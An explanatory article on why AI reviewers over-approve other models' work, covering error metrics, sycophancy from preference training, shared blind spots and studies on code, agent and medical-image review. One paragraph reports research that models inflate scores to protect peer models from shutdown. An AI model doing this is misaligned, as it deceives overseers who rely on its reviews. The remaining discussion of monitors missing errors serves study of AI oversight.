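# Agreeable AI reviewers: why language models tend to approve other models' work, and whether separating reviewer from author helps

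## What an over-agreeable AI reviewer is, and how its errors are counted

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict on it, usually "approve" or "reject". Increasingly, the work comes from another language model, the author model. A reviewer is over-agreeable when it approves much of the wrong work it is given. Researchers measure this tendency by giving reviewers work already known to be right or wrong and counting the verdicts.

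*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such piece of work, a patch to Django, which is a framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Django has a database filter, `__isnull`, whose argument should be either True or False, and an issue (a written request for a change) asked the project to reject anything else. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, added a line that checks whether the argument is one of (True, False), wrote a test for it and submitted the patch. Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the plausible-looking check still accepts 1, and the patch fails the project's official test for the issue. The researchers also showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, nine Django patches that each left out some required behaviour. The model saw the issue and the changed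 lines, and it approved all nine. The paper reports that when reviewers of the `__isnull` patch saw the agent's full record of steps, the majority vote was "uncertain", but when they saw the official test result, they consistently rejected the patch.

Developers use AI reviewers to grade models' answers on benchmarks, to review code and to decide whether an agent's next action is safe to carry out. Scientists have begun to use them to review papers as well. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identifies 2.8 million pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. At least one AI reviewer commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The dataset leaves out human reviews, so people may have reviewed the same changes too.

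### The error rates and their many names

The false approval rate is the share of wrong work that a reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of wrong work that it rejects. If the reviewer must either approve or reject, the detection rate is 100% minus the false approval rate.

The literature has no agreed names for these quantities, and the statistical vocabulary makes matters worse, because "positive" can mean either "this work is fine" or "this work has a fault". Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, take the first meaning, so that their "false positive" is a wrong solution that the reviewer accepted. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, also treat correct work as positive but report the same failure as a low "true negative rate". For Collot, Fraser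 and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, whose examples include judges that look for safety violations, the violation is the positive case, and a "false positive" is an acceptable answer that the judge flagged. Software engineers tend to use the word that way as well: in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers answer AI review comments, a false positive is a complaint about a problem that does not exist. Other authors avoid the statistical terms altogether, among them Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

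| Source | False approval rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | false positive rate | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Jain and colleagues | 1 − true negative rate | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Collot and colleagues | 1 − sensitivity | sensitivity, recall or true positive rate | false positive rate |
| Shen and colleagues | false success | 1 − false success | false alarm |
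| Guo and colleagues | miss rate | catch | over-rejection |

Some reviewers may also abstain, and then the detection rate and the false approval rate no longer add up to 100%. Guo and colleagues gave 137 submissions that contained no code changes to GPT-4.1, which answered "uncertain" on 126. Its false approval rate and detection rate on that set were therefore both at most 8%, so the low false approval rate did not mean that it caught the bad submissions.

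In tests with planted errors, detection can also mean that the review names the error researchers inserted. This differs from counting rejections, because a reviewer can reject wrong work for an irrelevant reason, or describe the fault and still approve the work. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 55 wrong patches at three settings each, for 495 reviews in all, and then had two of the same models code what each review had claimed. The reviewers rejected the patch 205 times, a detection rate of 41%. The review named the fault that made the patch wrong in 146 of those rejections and in 111 of the 290 approvals, which gives a detection rate of 52% by this second measure. No person checked the coding, but the gap is wide enough that any comparison of figures from the two kinds of test should note the difference.

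All of these rates depend on a judgment about which work is wrong. In the same study, a patch counted as wrong if it passed the benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a stricter set. When the researchers rechecked all 90 labels in their sample, they changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. After those corrections, a model classified the 55 patches labeled wrong and judged that, for 32 of them, the original issue did not require what the failing test checks. Some of the approvals counted as false in such data may therefore be defensible.

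### Leniency and discrimination

A high false approval rate can come from two different weaknesses. The reviewer may be lenient, with a low threshold for approving any work. Or it may discriminate poorly, which means it has trouble telling good work from bad at any threshold. Telling a reviewer to be stricter can correct leniency, but a reviewer that can't discriminate will just reject more good work along with the bad.

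Take two reviewers. The lenient one approves 95% of all work, correct or wrong, and the strict one rejects 90% of all work, correct or wrong. The strict reviewer has a detection rate of 90% and the lenient one a rate of 5%, yet neither verdict carries any information, and drawing lots in the same proportions would do as well. Youden's J, a statistic that comes from medical testing, makes this visible:

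J = detection rate − false rejection rate

For the lenient reviewer, J is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and for the strict one it is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A negative score means the reviewer rejects correct work more often than wrong work, so reversing its verdicts would improve them. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks reviewers in the same order.

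The Claude 5.5 experiment includes an example of each kind of change. It varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. Moving from low to medium effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate from 33% to 53% while its false rejection rate stayed at 6%, so J rose from 0.27 to 0.47. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also detected more at medium effort (36%, up from 22%), but its false rejection rate rose from 6% to 20%, so J stayed at 0.16. Haiku became stricter but no better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. The sample had only 35 correct patches, so the rise in false rejections amounts to five patches. The result illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about Haiku itself.

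J also has a practical meaning for anyone who uses a reviewer to compare author models. Write D for the detection rate, R for the false rejection rate and x for the true share of wrong work. The share that the reviewer rejects is then

y = D·x + R·(1 − x)

If two author models differ by Δx in their true share of wrong work, the reviewer will report a difference of (D − R)·Δx, or J·Δx. This is Collot and colleagues' main argument for choosing judges by J. A reviewer with a J of 0.21 shrinks a real gap of 10 percentage points to about 2 points, which is easy to miss in a modest sample.

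J does not separate the two weaknesses completely, because it also depends on the reviewer's threshold for rejection. For example, a reviewer might give each work a suspicion score, with the scores of correct and wrong works following two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 1.08 standard deviations apart. With a high cutoff for rejection, it detects 25% of wrong work and rejects 4% of correct work, so J is 0.21. With a lower cutoff, it detects 53% and rejects 16%, so J rises to 0.37 even though the reviewer is no better at telling correct work from wrong. A higher J after an instruction to be strict is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Checking whether judgement has improved requires graded scores, which many pass-or-fail reviewers do not supply.

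J also gives equal weight to false approvals and false rejections, but when code is about to go live, approving a fault usually does more damage than rejecting a good patch. A team may reasonably prefer the reviewer with the lower J if it makes the less damaging kind of mistake.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends heavily on how much of the incoming work is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 96% of correct works and 75% of wrong ones, rates close to those that Jain and colleagues found among models checking feedback on students' programs. Its accuracy would be 88.9% if 10 of 100 works were wrong, but 60.5% if 50 were wrong.

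| | 10 of 100 works wrong | 50 of 100 works wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct works approved | 86.4 | 48.0 |
| Wrong works approved | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 88.9% | 60.5% |
| Share of approved work that is wrong | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first case the reviewer's accuracy is 88.9%, slightly below the 90% it would score by approving everything without reading it. The review achieves little, since 8.0% of the approved work is still wrong, compared with 10% of the work before review. In the second case the reviewer behaves exactly as before, but its accuracy drops to 60.5% and 43.9% of the work it approves is wrong.

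The arithmetic is simpler in odds. An approval multiplies the odds that a work is wrong by the false approval rate divided by the share of correct work approved, here 0.75/0.96, or 0.78. Odds of 1 to 9 become 0.78 to 9, and even odds become 0.78 to 1. If a reviewer's J is zero, the two rates are equal, so the multiplier is 1 and approval doesn't change the odds.

Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of review as "verifier gain", the share of approved work that is correct minus the share of all work that is correct. In the example, the gain is 2.0 points when 10 works are wrong and 6.1 points when 50 are. Shen and colleagues made a similar calculation from the rates they measured for Opus 5.5 at medium effort. They estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. At that rate, 9.1% of approved patches would be wrong. If half of the incoming patches were wrong,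 a third of the approved ones would be.

The worse of two reviewers can also have the higher accuracy. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items, while judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, because most items were acceptable, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

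### Degrees of separation between reviewer and author

People usually propose improving a reviewer by making it more independent of the author. This structural separation comes in degrees, each of which changes something different.

At one end, the author model judges its own work in the same conversation where it wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this. The model may rate the work in the same response that contains it, or in its next response, after a user asks. In both, the layout of the conversation shows that the work is the model's own.

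A fresh conversation removes that mark. The same model now receives the work in a user's message, like any other document, without the earlier exchange. Its weights, the numbers that are set in training and govern its responses, stay the same, so an error that comes from a gap in its training can persist.

A second model of the same family has different weights, and often a different size, but shares much of its data and training with the author. A reviewer from another family also has a different developer and different training methods, but its data still overlaps with the author's because developers draw on much of the same public text. Definitions of a family vary, and Lu and colleagues put a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) and its further-trained version in separate families. Their cross-family results can therefore include two models from one developer's line.

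Using a separate institution for review changes who chooses the reviewer, who writes its instructions and who bears the consequences of an unwelcome rejection, but it does not necessarily change the model. An outside auditor may run the same model that wrote the work, and a company may use a rival's model while keeping every decision about its use in-house. Because institutional independence and model independence can each exist without the other, a study of one provides little evidence about the other.

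Public records rarely show which kind of separation was in place. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 208,145 pull requests that the same product had written and reviewed, and 45,269 that one product had written and another had reviewed, with some pull requests in both groups. But they could identify only the products, not the models behind them. Two products may run the same model, and one product may offer several.

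The material given to the reviewer can also vary independently. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews. The company later re-ran its AI review on the change and supplied the other code repositories needed to understand it. With that material, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the earlier Opus 4.6 did not. An experiment that both replaces the reviewer and supplies more material can't show which change made the difference.

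## Possible reasons for approval, and what each predicts about separation

The Claude Code case suggests that a reviewer may approve faulty work because it cannot see the material that would expose the fault. Researchers have proposed at least four other reasons. The reviewer may lack the same knowledge that the author lacked. It may find text like its own more plausible, its training may have rewarded agreement, or it may stay consistent with what it wrote earlier in the conversation. Several of these reasons can apply to the same review. The choice of remedy depends on which ones apply, because they lead to different predictions about which degree of separation should help.

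### Missing evidence

A user asked an AI assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they were not enough to answer the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed a judge the answer alone three times, and the judge found no error each time. When they attached the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the range.

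This can happen to a reviewer of any ability. The assistant's answer would be right if the passages didn't mention cost and wrong if they included a figure. A reviewer that sees only the answer receives the same input in both cases, so it can't tell which is true, though background knowledge may help it guess.

On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired with source documents, Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it, with a Youden's J of 0.55 compared with 0.17. In a separate test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the material still found 98% of the errors found with all of it.

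These results show that reviewers are worse at telling correct work from faulty work when evidence is missing, but not that they become lenient. In some of the same experiments, the judge without the source complained too much, and a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Missing evidence would explain false approval only if the reviewer also approved by default when it saw no fault. Reviewers do not always do this. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 submissions with no code in them, it mostly answered "uncertain".

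### Missing knowledge

A reviewer may have all the relevant material but not know enough to use it. If it does not apply the rule that Python treats 1 as equal to True, it will miss the fault in the `__isnull` check, just as the author did. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that how well a model could grade answers to a question was strongly connected to whether it could answer that question itself. A judge could agree well with human graders overall and still struggle to grade answers to the questions it could not answer.

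Supplying the missing knowledge helped more than using a stronger judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with human graders when given high-quality reference answers than GPT-4o did with model-written references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala for the claim that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

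When many different answers are acceptable, judges that rely only on a reference answer mark down correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several such judges does not remove the error because they all make it. Kumar and colleagues found something similar on news summaries, where placing a correct reference summary beside the source article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped.

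### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of one), so it also assigns a likelihood to any whole text. According to the familiarity explanation, reviewers treat text they find likely as good. Models in the same family learn from much the same data, so a reviewer from the author's family should also find the author's phrasing and usual mistakes likely.

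*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured the first part of this. Text from the judge's own family had a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for text from other families. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical token had a probability of about 50% in same-family text and 25% in other text. Adding likelihood to the statistical model reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%.

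The reduction is large, but it does not establish a cause. Some third factor could make a text both easier to predict and better rated, or the predictable text could be better. If it is better, correcting a judge's preference for it can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an example involving length. In one set of summaries, human raters, like the judge, tended to score longer ones higher. Correcting the judge's preference for length lowered its success at picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

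Familiarity also leaves some of the favouritism unexplained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge. The judges still favoured their own, with a ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one (1 means no preference). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), scores changed when the experimenters attributed the same text to a different author, which the text's familiarity cannot explain.

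### Rewarded agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. One likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement higher.

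Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training then makes a model more agreeable. In their idealised account, training reweights the responses that the model could already give:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β·r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the strength of the training. When β is small, agreement with a false belief rises if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, and agreement always earns one unit more than correction. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. A model that had never agreed would still never agree, because there would be no agreeing responses to reweight. Under stronger training, the average reward may not predict whether agreement rises, because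 a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user voices a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Preference training therefore does not always push towards agreement, although the RLHF-trained model in the study was more sycophantic overall than it had been before RLHF.

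The sycophancy theory covers agreement with a user's false belief, but a review request need not express any belief. The theory applies to reviewers only if the prompt signals a view of the work. "Please confirm this fix so we can ship it" signals one, and an author's confident summary may too. Unlike the other explanations, sycophancy predicts that reviewers will reject more work, both good and bad, when the requester voices doubt.

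In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. A model was more likely to adopt the opposing answer when a user proposed it in a follow-up message than when the model had to choose between both answers shown side by side. Casual remarks, such as a bare statement of what the answer should be, swayed models more than formally worded critiques did, even when the remarks gave little or no justification. A neutral request that presents the work as one item to assess should therefore reduce this kind of error without changing the model. Switching to a model from another family should help less if its developer also trained it on human preferences for agreeable answers.

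### Consistency with earlier turns

A language model generates each token from everything before it, including its own mistakes. Once the conversation contains a wrong step, the model may be more likely to accept the step than to retract it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same errors either in their own output or in text from outside. Models often corrected an error in outside text but missed it in their own output. This shortfall averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Appending the word "Wait" to the model's output reduced the shortfall by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the knowledge to find these errors but did not use it. The paper suggests that training may be responsible, because models that have seen few examples of error correction rarely produce words such as "wait" or "but" after their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction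 Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that methods for improving self-correction do not explain why generating a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it.

For reviews, consistency predicts self-attribution bias, which a fresh conversation should largely remove. But consistency can explain only approvals in the author's own conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had no earlier turns to stay consistent with when it approved the nine faulty Django patches.

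Research from 2026 suggests that a reviewer may also approve work to protect the model that wrote it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown without being told to, and *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways they do it.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation implies if everything else about the review stays the same. The column for a separate institution assumes that it runs the same model as the author, since the other columns cover the effect of a different model.

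| Explanation | Fresh conversation, same model | Second model of the same family | Model from another family | Separate institution | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No help | No help | No help | Helps only if it obtains the evidence | Source, specification or test result |
| Missing knowledge | No help | Helps where it knows more | Helps where its gaps differ | No help | Correct reference answer |
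| Familiar text | No help | Little help | Should help | No help | Checks that ignore wording, such as tests |
| Rewarded agreement | Helps if it removes the requester's view | Little help | Little help if its training was similar | Helps if it writes neutral instructions | Neutral request |
| Consistency with earlier turns | Should remove the effect | No further help | No further help | No further help | Fresh conversation |

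If most of the improvement comes from opening a fresh conversation, consistency is the most likely cause, though sycophancy is also possible if the old conversation contained the user's opinion. If detection improves further with a reviewer from another model family, that suggests knowledge or familiarity also contributes. But the new reviewer may be better at the task, so a fair test has to compare reviewers of similar ability or have each of two models review the work of both.

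### The mathematics of shared blind spots

Missing knowledge puts a ceiling on what repeated review can achieve. Suppose that a share u of wrong works rests on errors that the reviewer shares with the author and never catches. It catches each of the remaining errors with probability s in any one review. The detection rate of a single review is then

D₁ = (1 − u)·s

Now run n reviews of the same kind and reject the work if any of them rejects it. An error outside the blind spot escapes all n reviews with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so

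Dₙ = (1 − u)·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

However large n becomes, Dₙ never exceeds 1 − u.

With u = 0.4 and s = 0.7, one review detects 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of wrong works. Two reviews detect 0.6 × 0.91 = 54.6%, three detect 58.4% and four detect 59.5%, just short of the 60% ceiling. A different reviewer with the same s but a blind spot of u = 0.15 detects 0.85 × 0.7 = 59.5% in a single review, the same share as four reviews from the first reviewer.

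Extra reviews also reject more correct work. If each review independently rejects 6% of correct works, the rate Shen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews reject 11.6% and four reject 21.9%. J for the first reviewer rises from 0.36 with one review to 0.43 with two, then falls to 0.38 with four, because the third and fourth reviews together raise the false rejection rate more than the detection rate.

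The same ceiling appears in Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, as part of a theorem on models that check one another's claims. In the theorem, α is the share of claims that are wrong before checking, c is the share of wrong claims in a blind spot common to all the critics, and δ is the probability that at least one critic flags a wrong claim outside it. A flag leads to a successful repair or rejection with probability ρ. The share of claims that are still wrong after one round is

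α·[c + (1 − c)·(1 − ρδ)]

The first term in the brackets is the blind spot, which checking does not reduce. The second is the catchable errors that remain because no critic flagged them or because the repair failed. If m independent critics each have sensitivity s and every repair succeeds, then δ = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ and ρ = 1, so checking removes a share (1 − c)·(1 − (1 − s)ᵐ) of the errors. This is the formula for Dₙ with c in place of u and m in place of n.

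The theorem also gives the number of critics needed for a target error rate, or shows that no number is enough. With α = 10%, c = 0.4 and s = 0.7, two critics bring the error rate below 5%, and four bring it below 4.1%. No number of critics can bring it down to 3%, because the blind spot alone leaves 4% of all claims wrong. Reaching 3% requires a smaller c, which Gutiérrez suggests seeking through new evidence, tools, human expertise, independent training data or formal checks. The result assumes that repairs introduce no new errors. It also takes c and s as given. Gutiérrez says that anyone who deploys such a system must estimate them, and the paper's numerical examples use illustrative values.

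*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) expresses the ceiling in terms of information. Let Z be whatever determines where a model family fails. If the verdicts depend on correctness only through Z and the work itself, then the reviews together carry at most as much information about correctness as Z does, however many there are. The paper concludes that many approvals are worth no more than one, but this does not follow from its theorem, and in the example above the second review clearly added information.

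Its warning about false confidence holds up better. The first reviewer approves 58% of wrong works per review. If ten such reviews were independent, a wrong work would have a 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%, chance of passing all ten. The actual chance is 40%, because errors in the reviewer's blind spot pass every time.

The paper recommends a fresh conversation with the same model, on the grounds that this partly resets Z. That is reasonable if the failure comes from earlier reasoning in the conversation, but not if it comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

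### Correcting a judge statistically

Someone who wants to know only how often an author model is right, not which works are wrong, can have people check a small sample, measure how far the judge's verdicts deviate from the truth, and adjust the judge's score for the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much human checking this can avoid.

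Let ρ now be the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased estimate is only as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone. By the central theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

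The bound is a best case. The correlation depends on J:

ρ² = b(1 − b)·J² / (a(1 − a))

where b is the share of work that is correct and a is the share that the judge approves. For the earlier example of a reviewer with a J of 0.21, which approves 93.9% of everything when 90% of the work is correct, ρ² is about 0.07. After the best possible correction, its verdicts make 100 human labels worth about 107.

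Dorner and colleagues also show how an uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets them right and 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 80 that both have right and 10 that both have wrong, while B agrees on only 85. The judge gives A the higher score, although B is the better model, because B shares fewer of the judge's errors.

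The theorem assumes that judging the work is about as hard as doing it. Where checking is much easier, or a specialised evaluator has plenty of training data, the judge may be more accurate than the author and the limit of two no longer applies. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the author, the limit rises to four. Yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two in the experiments on MMLU (exam questions) and MT-Bench (chatbot conversations), except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Graded scores did somewhat better and slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than its judge.

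### Estimating a blind spot

The size of u is an empirical matter, and a single detection rate cannot reveal it. A rate of 42% fits a reviewer with u = 0.4 and s = 0.7, but it also fits one with no blind spot at all that catches every error 42% of the time. The two respond differently to repetition. A second review would raise the detection rate of the first to 54.6% and of the second to 66.4%. In the simple model, two measured rates are therefore enough to recover both quantities:

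s = 2 − D₂/D₁ and u = 1 − D₁/s

The calculation assumes that all errors outside the blind spot are equally easy to catch. Real errors vary, and one that a reviewer catches in 5% of attempts will look much like one it never catches. An estimate from two reviews will therefore tend to overstate u. More repetitions would help to distinguish errors that are rarely caught from those that are never caught.

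Even an accurate estimate of u would not show that the reviewer shares these errors with the author, because some errors are hard for every model to detect. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give the same reviewer work by different authors, and give the same work to different reviewers. If a model misses more errors in work by models in its own family than in equally difficult work from other sources, at least some of those misses come from what the family has in common.

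## Tests on code, reasoning and agent tasks with known answers

Such comparisons need work already known to be correct or wrong, for example from expert labels, hidden tests or a script that inspects the result. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 gave reviewers such work: feedback on student programs, recordings of agents at work, answers to questions about medical images, and changes to open-source software. Reviewers in all four approved a large share of the wrong work. The share of correct work they rejected varied more.

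### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Language models wrote line-by-line feedback to help the students repair them. Human experts labelled every item of feedback from six of these author models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback either made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written. Labelling five of the six sets took about 200 hours. Of the 5,973 labelled items, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

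Fourteen models then reviewed the feedback. Each received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, included a warning that it might be invalid, and required a short analysis before each verdict. Most models correctly classified more than 96% of the valid items but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

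Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid items but also 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other reviewer. Its J was 0.37, compared with about 0.21 for a reviewer at the typical rates. But it may have been stricter than the others without being any better at telling valid feedback from invalid, because moving one reviewer's cutoff in the earlier bell-curve example produced both sets of rates.

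The reviewers also tended to miss the same items. All 14 missed the same 26% or 29% of the invalid feedback (the paper gives both figures). If each had independently missed 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed only 1.8% of them. Some of this overlap may come from items that are hard for any reviewer, so it does not prove a blind spot specific to language models. But no vote among these reviewers could catch the items they all missed.

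The study covers one narrow task, and its newest reviewers date from 2025. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a reviewer had not reproduced the feedback or its line number accurately enough for the researchers to match the verdict to the feedback. Repairs reduced this to 3.5%.

### A minority veto and a statistical correction

Jain and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which use the human labels. The simpler one is a minority veto, which counts a piece of feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 reviewers reject it. The veto detected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and recognised 95.5% of the valid feedback.

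The veto did much better at estimating what share of an author model's feedback was valid. After the repairs, its largest error for any of the six author models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single reviewer. The veto's estimates are good largely because its two kinds of mistake offset each other. If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, it would approve about 52 of those and reject about 42 valid ones. The resulting estimate would be 93.5% valid, close to the true 92.5%, even though about 94 verdicts were wrong. The researchers used the labels to help choose the threshold of four, so another task may need a different one.

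The second remedy corrects the estimate explicitly. Let p be the share of all work that a reviewer approves, a the share of valid work that it approves, and f its false approval rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for a reviewer's overall verdicts gives the true share of valid work:

g = (p − f) / (a − f)

The denominator, J, is a − f. Suppose a reviewer approves 96% of correct work (a = 0.96) and 75% of incorrect work (f = 0.75). If it approves 93% of an author's work (p = 0.93), the corrected estimate of the share that is correct (g) is 0.18/0.21, or 86%. This estimate is fragile because J is low, so an error of one percentage point in p moves g by almost five points.

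Jain and colleagues therefore fitted all the models together. They used 196 approval rates, one for each pairing of 14 authors and 14 reviewers, to estimate 42 unknowns: a g for each author, and an a and an f for each reviewer. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The researchers then penalised estimates that differed from the human-labelled values, giving most weight to the reviewers' detection rates. Labels for one author reduced the error to that of the best veto. With labels for five authors, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

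This helps a developer compare author models, but it does not show which items are wrong. It also assumes that a reviewer's error rates are the same for every author, which the study of changes to open-source software contradicts for some current models.

### Expectations before the verdict

An agent's work is harder to check than a line of feedback, because the reviewer has to follow a long series of screenshots and actions. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied models that judge whether an agent completed its task. The tasks came from VisualWebArena (910 tasks on websites), OSWorld (369 tasks in desktop applications) and robomimic, a robot simulator in which the agent had to fit a hook into a base and hang a wrench on it. In one example, a user asked the agent to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart, and the reviewer approved a flawed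 attempt and wrote a justification for it.

Each benchmark comes with scripts that check the final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. The researchers found faults in VisualWebArena's scripts, including text-handling errors and requirements that did not match the task, and corrected the clear cases. The corrected scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of attempts. The researchers also fixed bugs in the web environment, because attempts that end at a "page not found" error are easy to reject and so make a reviewer look better than it is.

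"Agreement bias" is the tendency to approve flawed attempts. Across more than 13 model families and 28 prompt designs, the detection rate for flawed attempts fell as low as 50%. The bias was worse when reviewers had to choose between success and failure than when they could use a graded scale, and it grew with the gap in ability between agent and reviewer. It affected even a reviewer that recognised more than 90% of the successful attempts.

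Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority verdict did not help much, because voting removes random variation around the model's most common verdict but doesn't correct that verdict when it is wrong. If a model approves a particular failed attempt 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent verdicts will approve it 75% of the time.

The proposed remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the review into two steps:

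1. The model sees the task and only a little of the attempt, such as the first screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should look like.
2. The model sees the whole attempt together with its own description and gives a verdict.

The order matters because a model that has already seen the agent's actions may adjust its criteria for success to fit them, and in the first step it hasn't seen them. The method needs no training or second model.

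Detection rose by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. If half the attempts had failed, a 25-point rise in detection would by itself raise accuracy by 12.5 points, so a 14-point gain would mean the reviewer had not also rejected more correct attempts. But these are the largest gains, and they may come from different models or tasks.

The better verdicts also helped agents that received them while working. Task completion rose by 9 points on VisualWebArena, 5 on OSWorld and 8 on the robot task. This supports the idea that the reviewers already had the information needed to recognize success but weren't using it. A reviewer that lacks this information may form expectations that are as wrong as the work it is checking.

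### Medical images and shared mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images from five public datasets. Each model answered the questions, then reviewed its own answers in a fresh conversation that included the image and question. The datasets' reference answers determined which answers were right.

The researchers compared several review methods, including the two-step method of Andrade and colleagues. The table shows results averaged over models and datasets. The false rejection rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy and false approval rates in the paper.

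| Way of reviewing | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 73% | 16% | 0.11 |
| Answer the question again, then compare | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Describe the image first, then judge | 59% | 26% | 0.16 |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 0.22 |

The second row is the most informative about causes. In this version, the model answered the question again without seeing its first answer. It still approved 90% of the wrong answers, more than in a plain review, because it usually reached the same wrong answer again. Hiding the work removes any pressure to agree with it, but doesn't stop the reviewer from making the same mistake.

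The two-step method improved detection by 14 points here, but false rejections rose by 9. Under the bell-curve model, the distance between the scores of correct and wrong answers grew only from 0.38 to 0.43 standard deviations, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for rejection. This calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over 30 combinations of model and dataset. The results still suggest that stating expectations first helps less when the reviewing model's expectations are unreliable.

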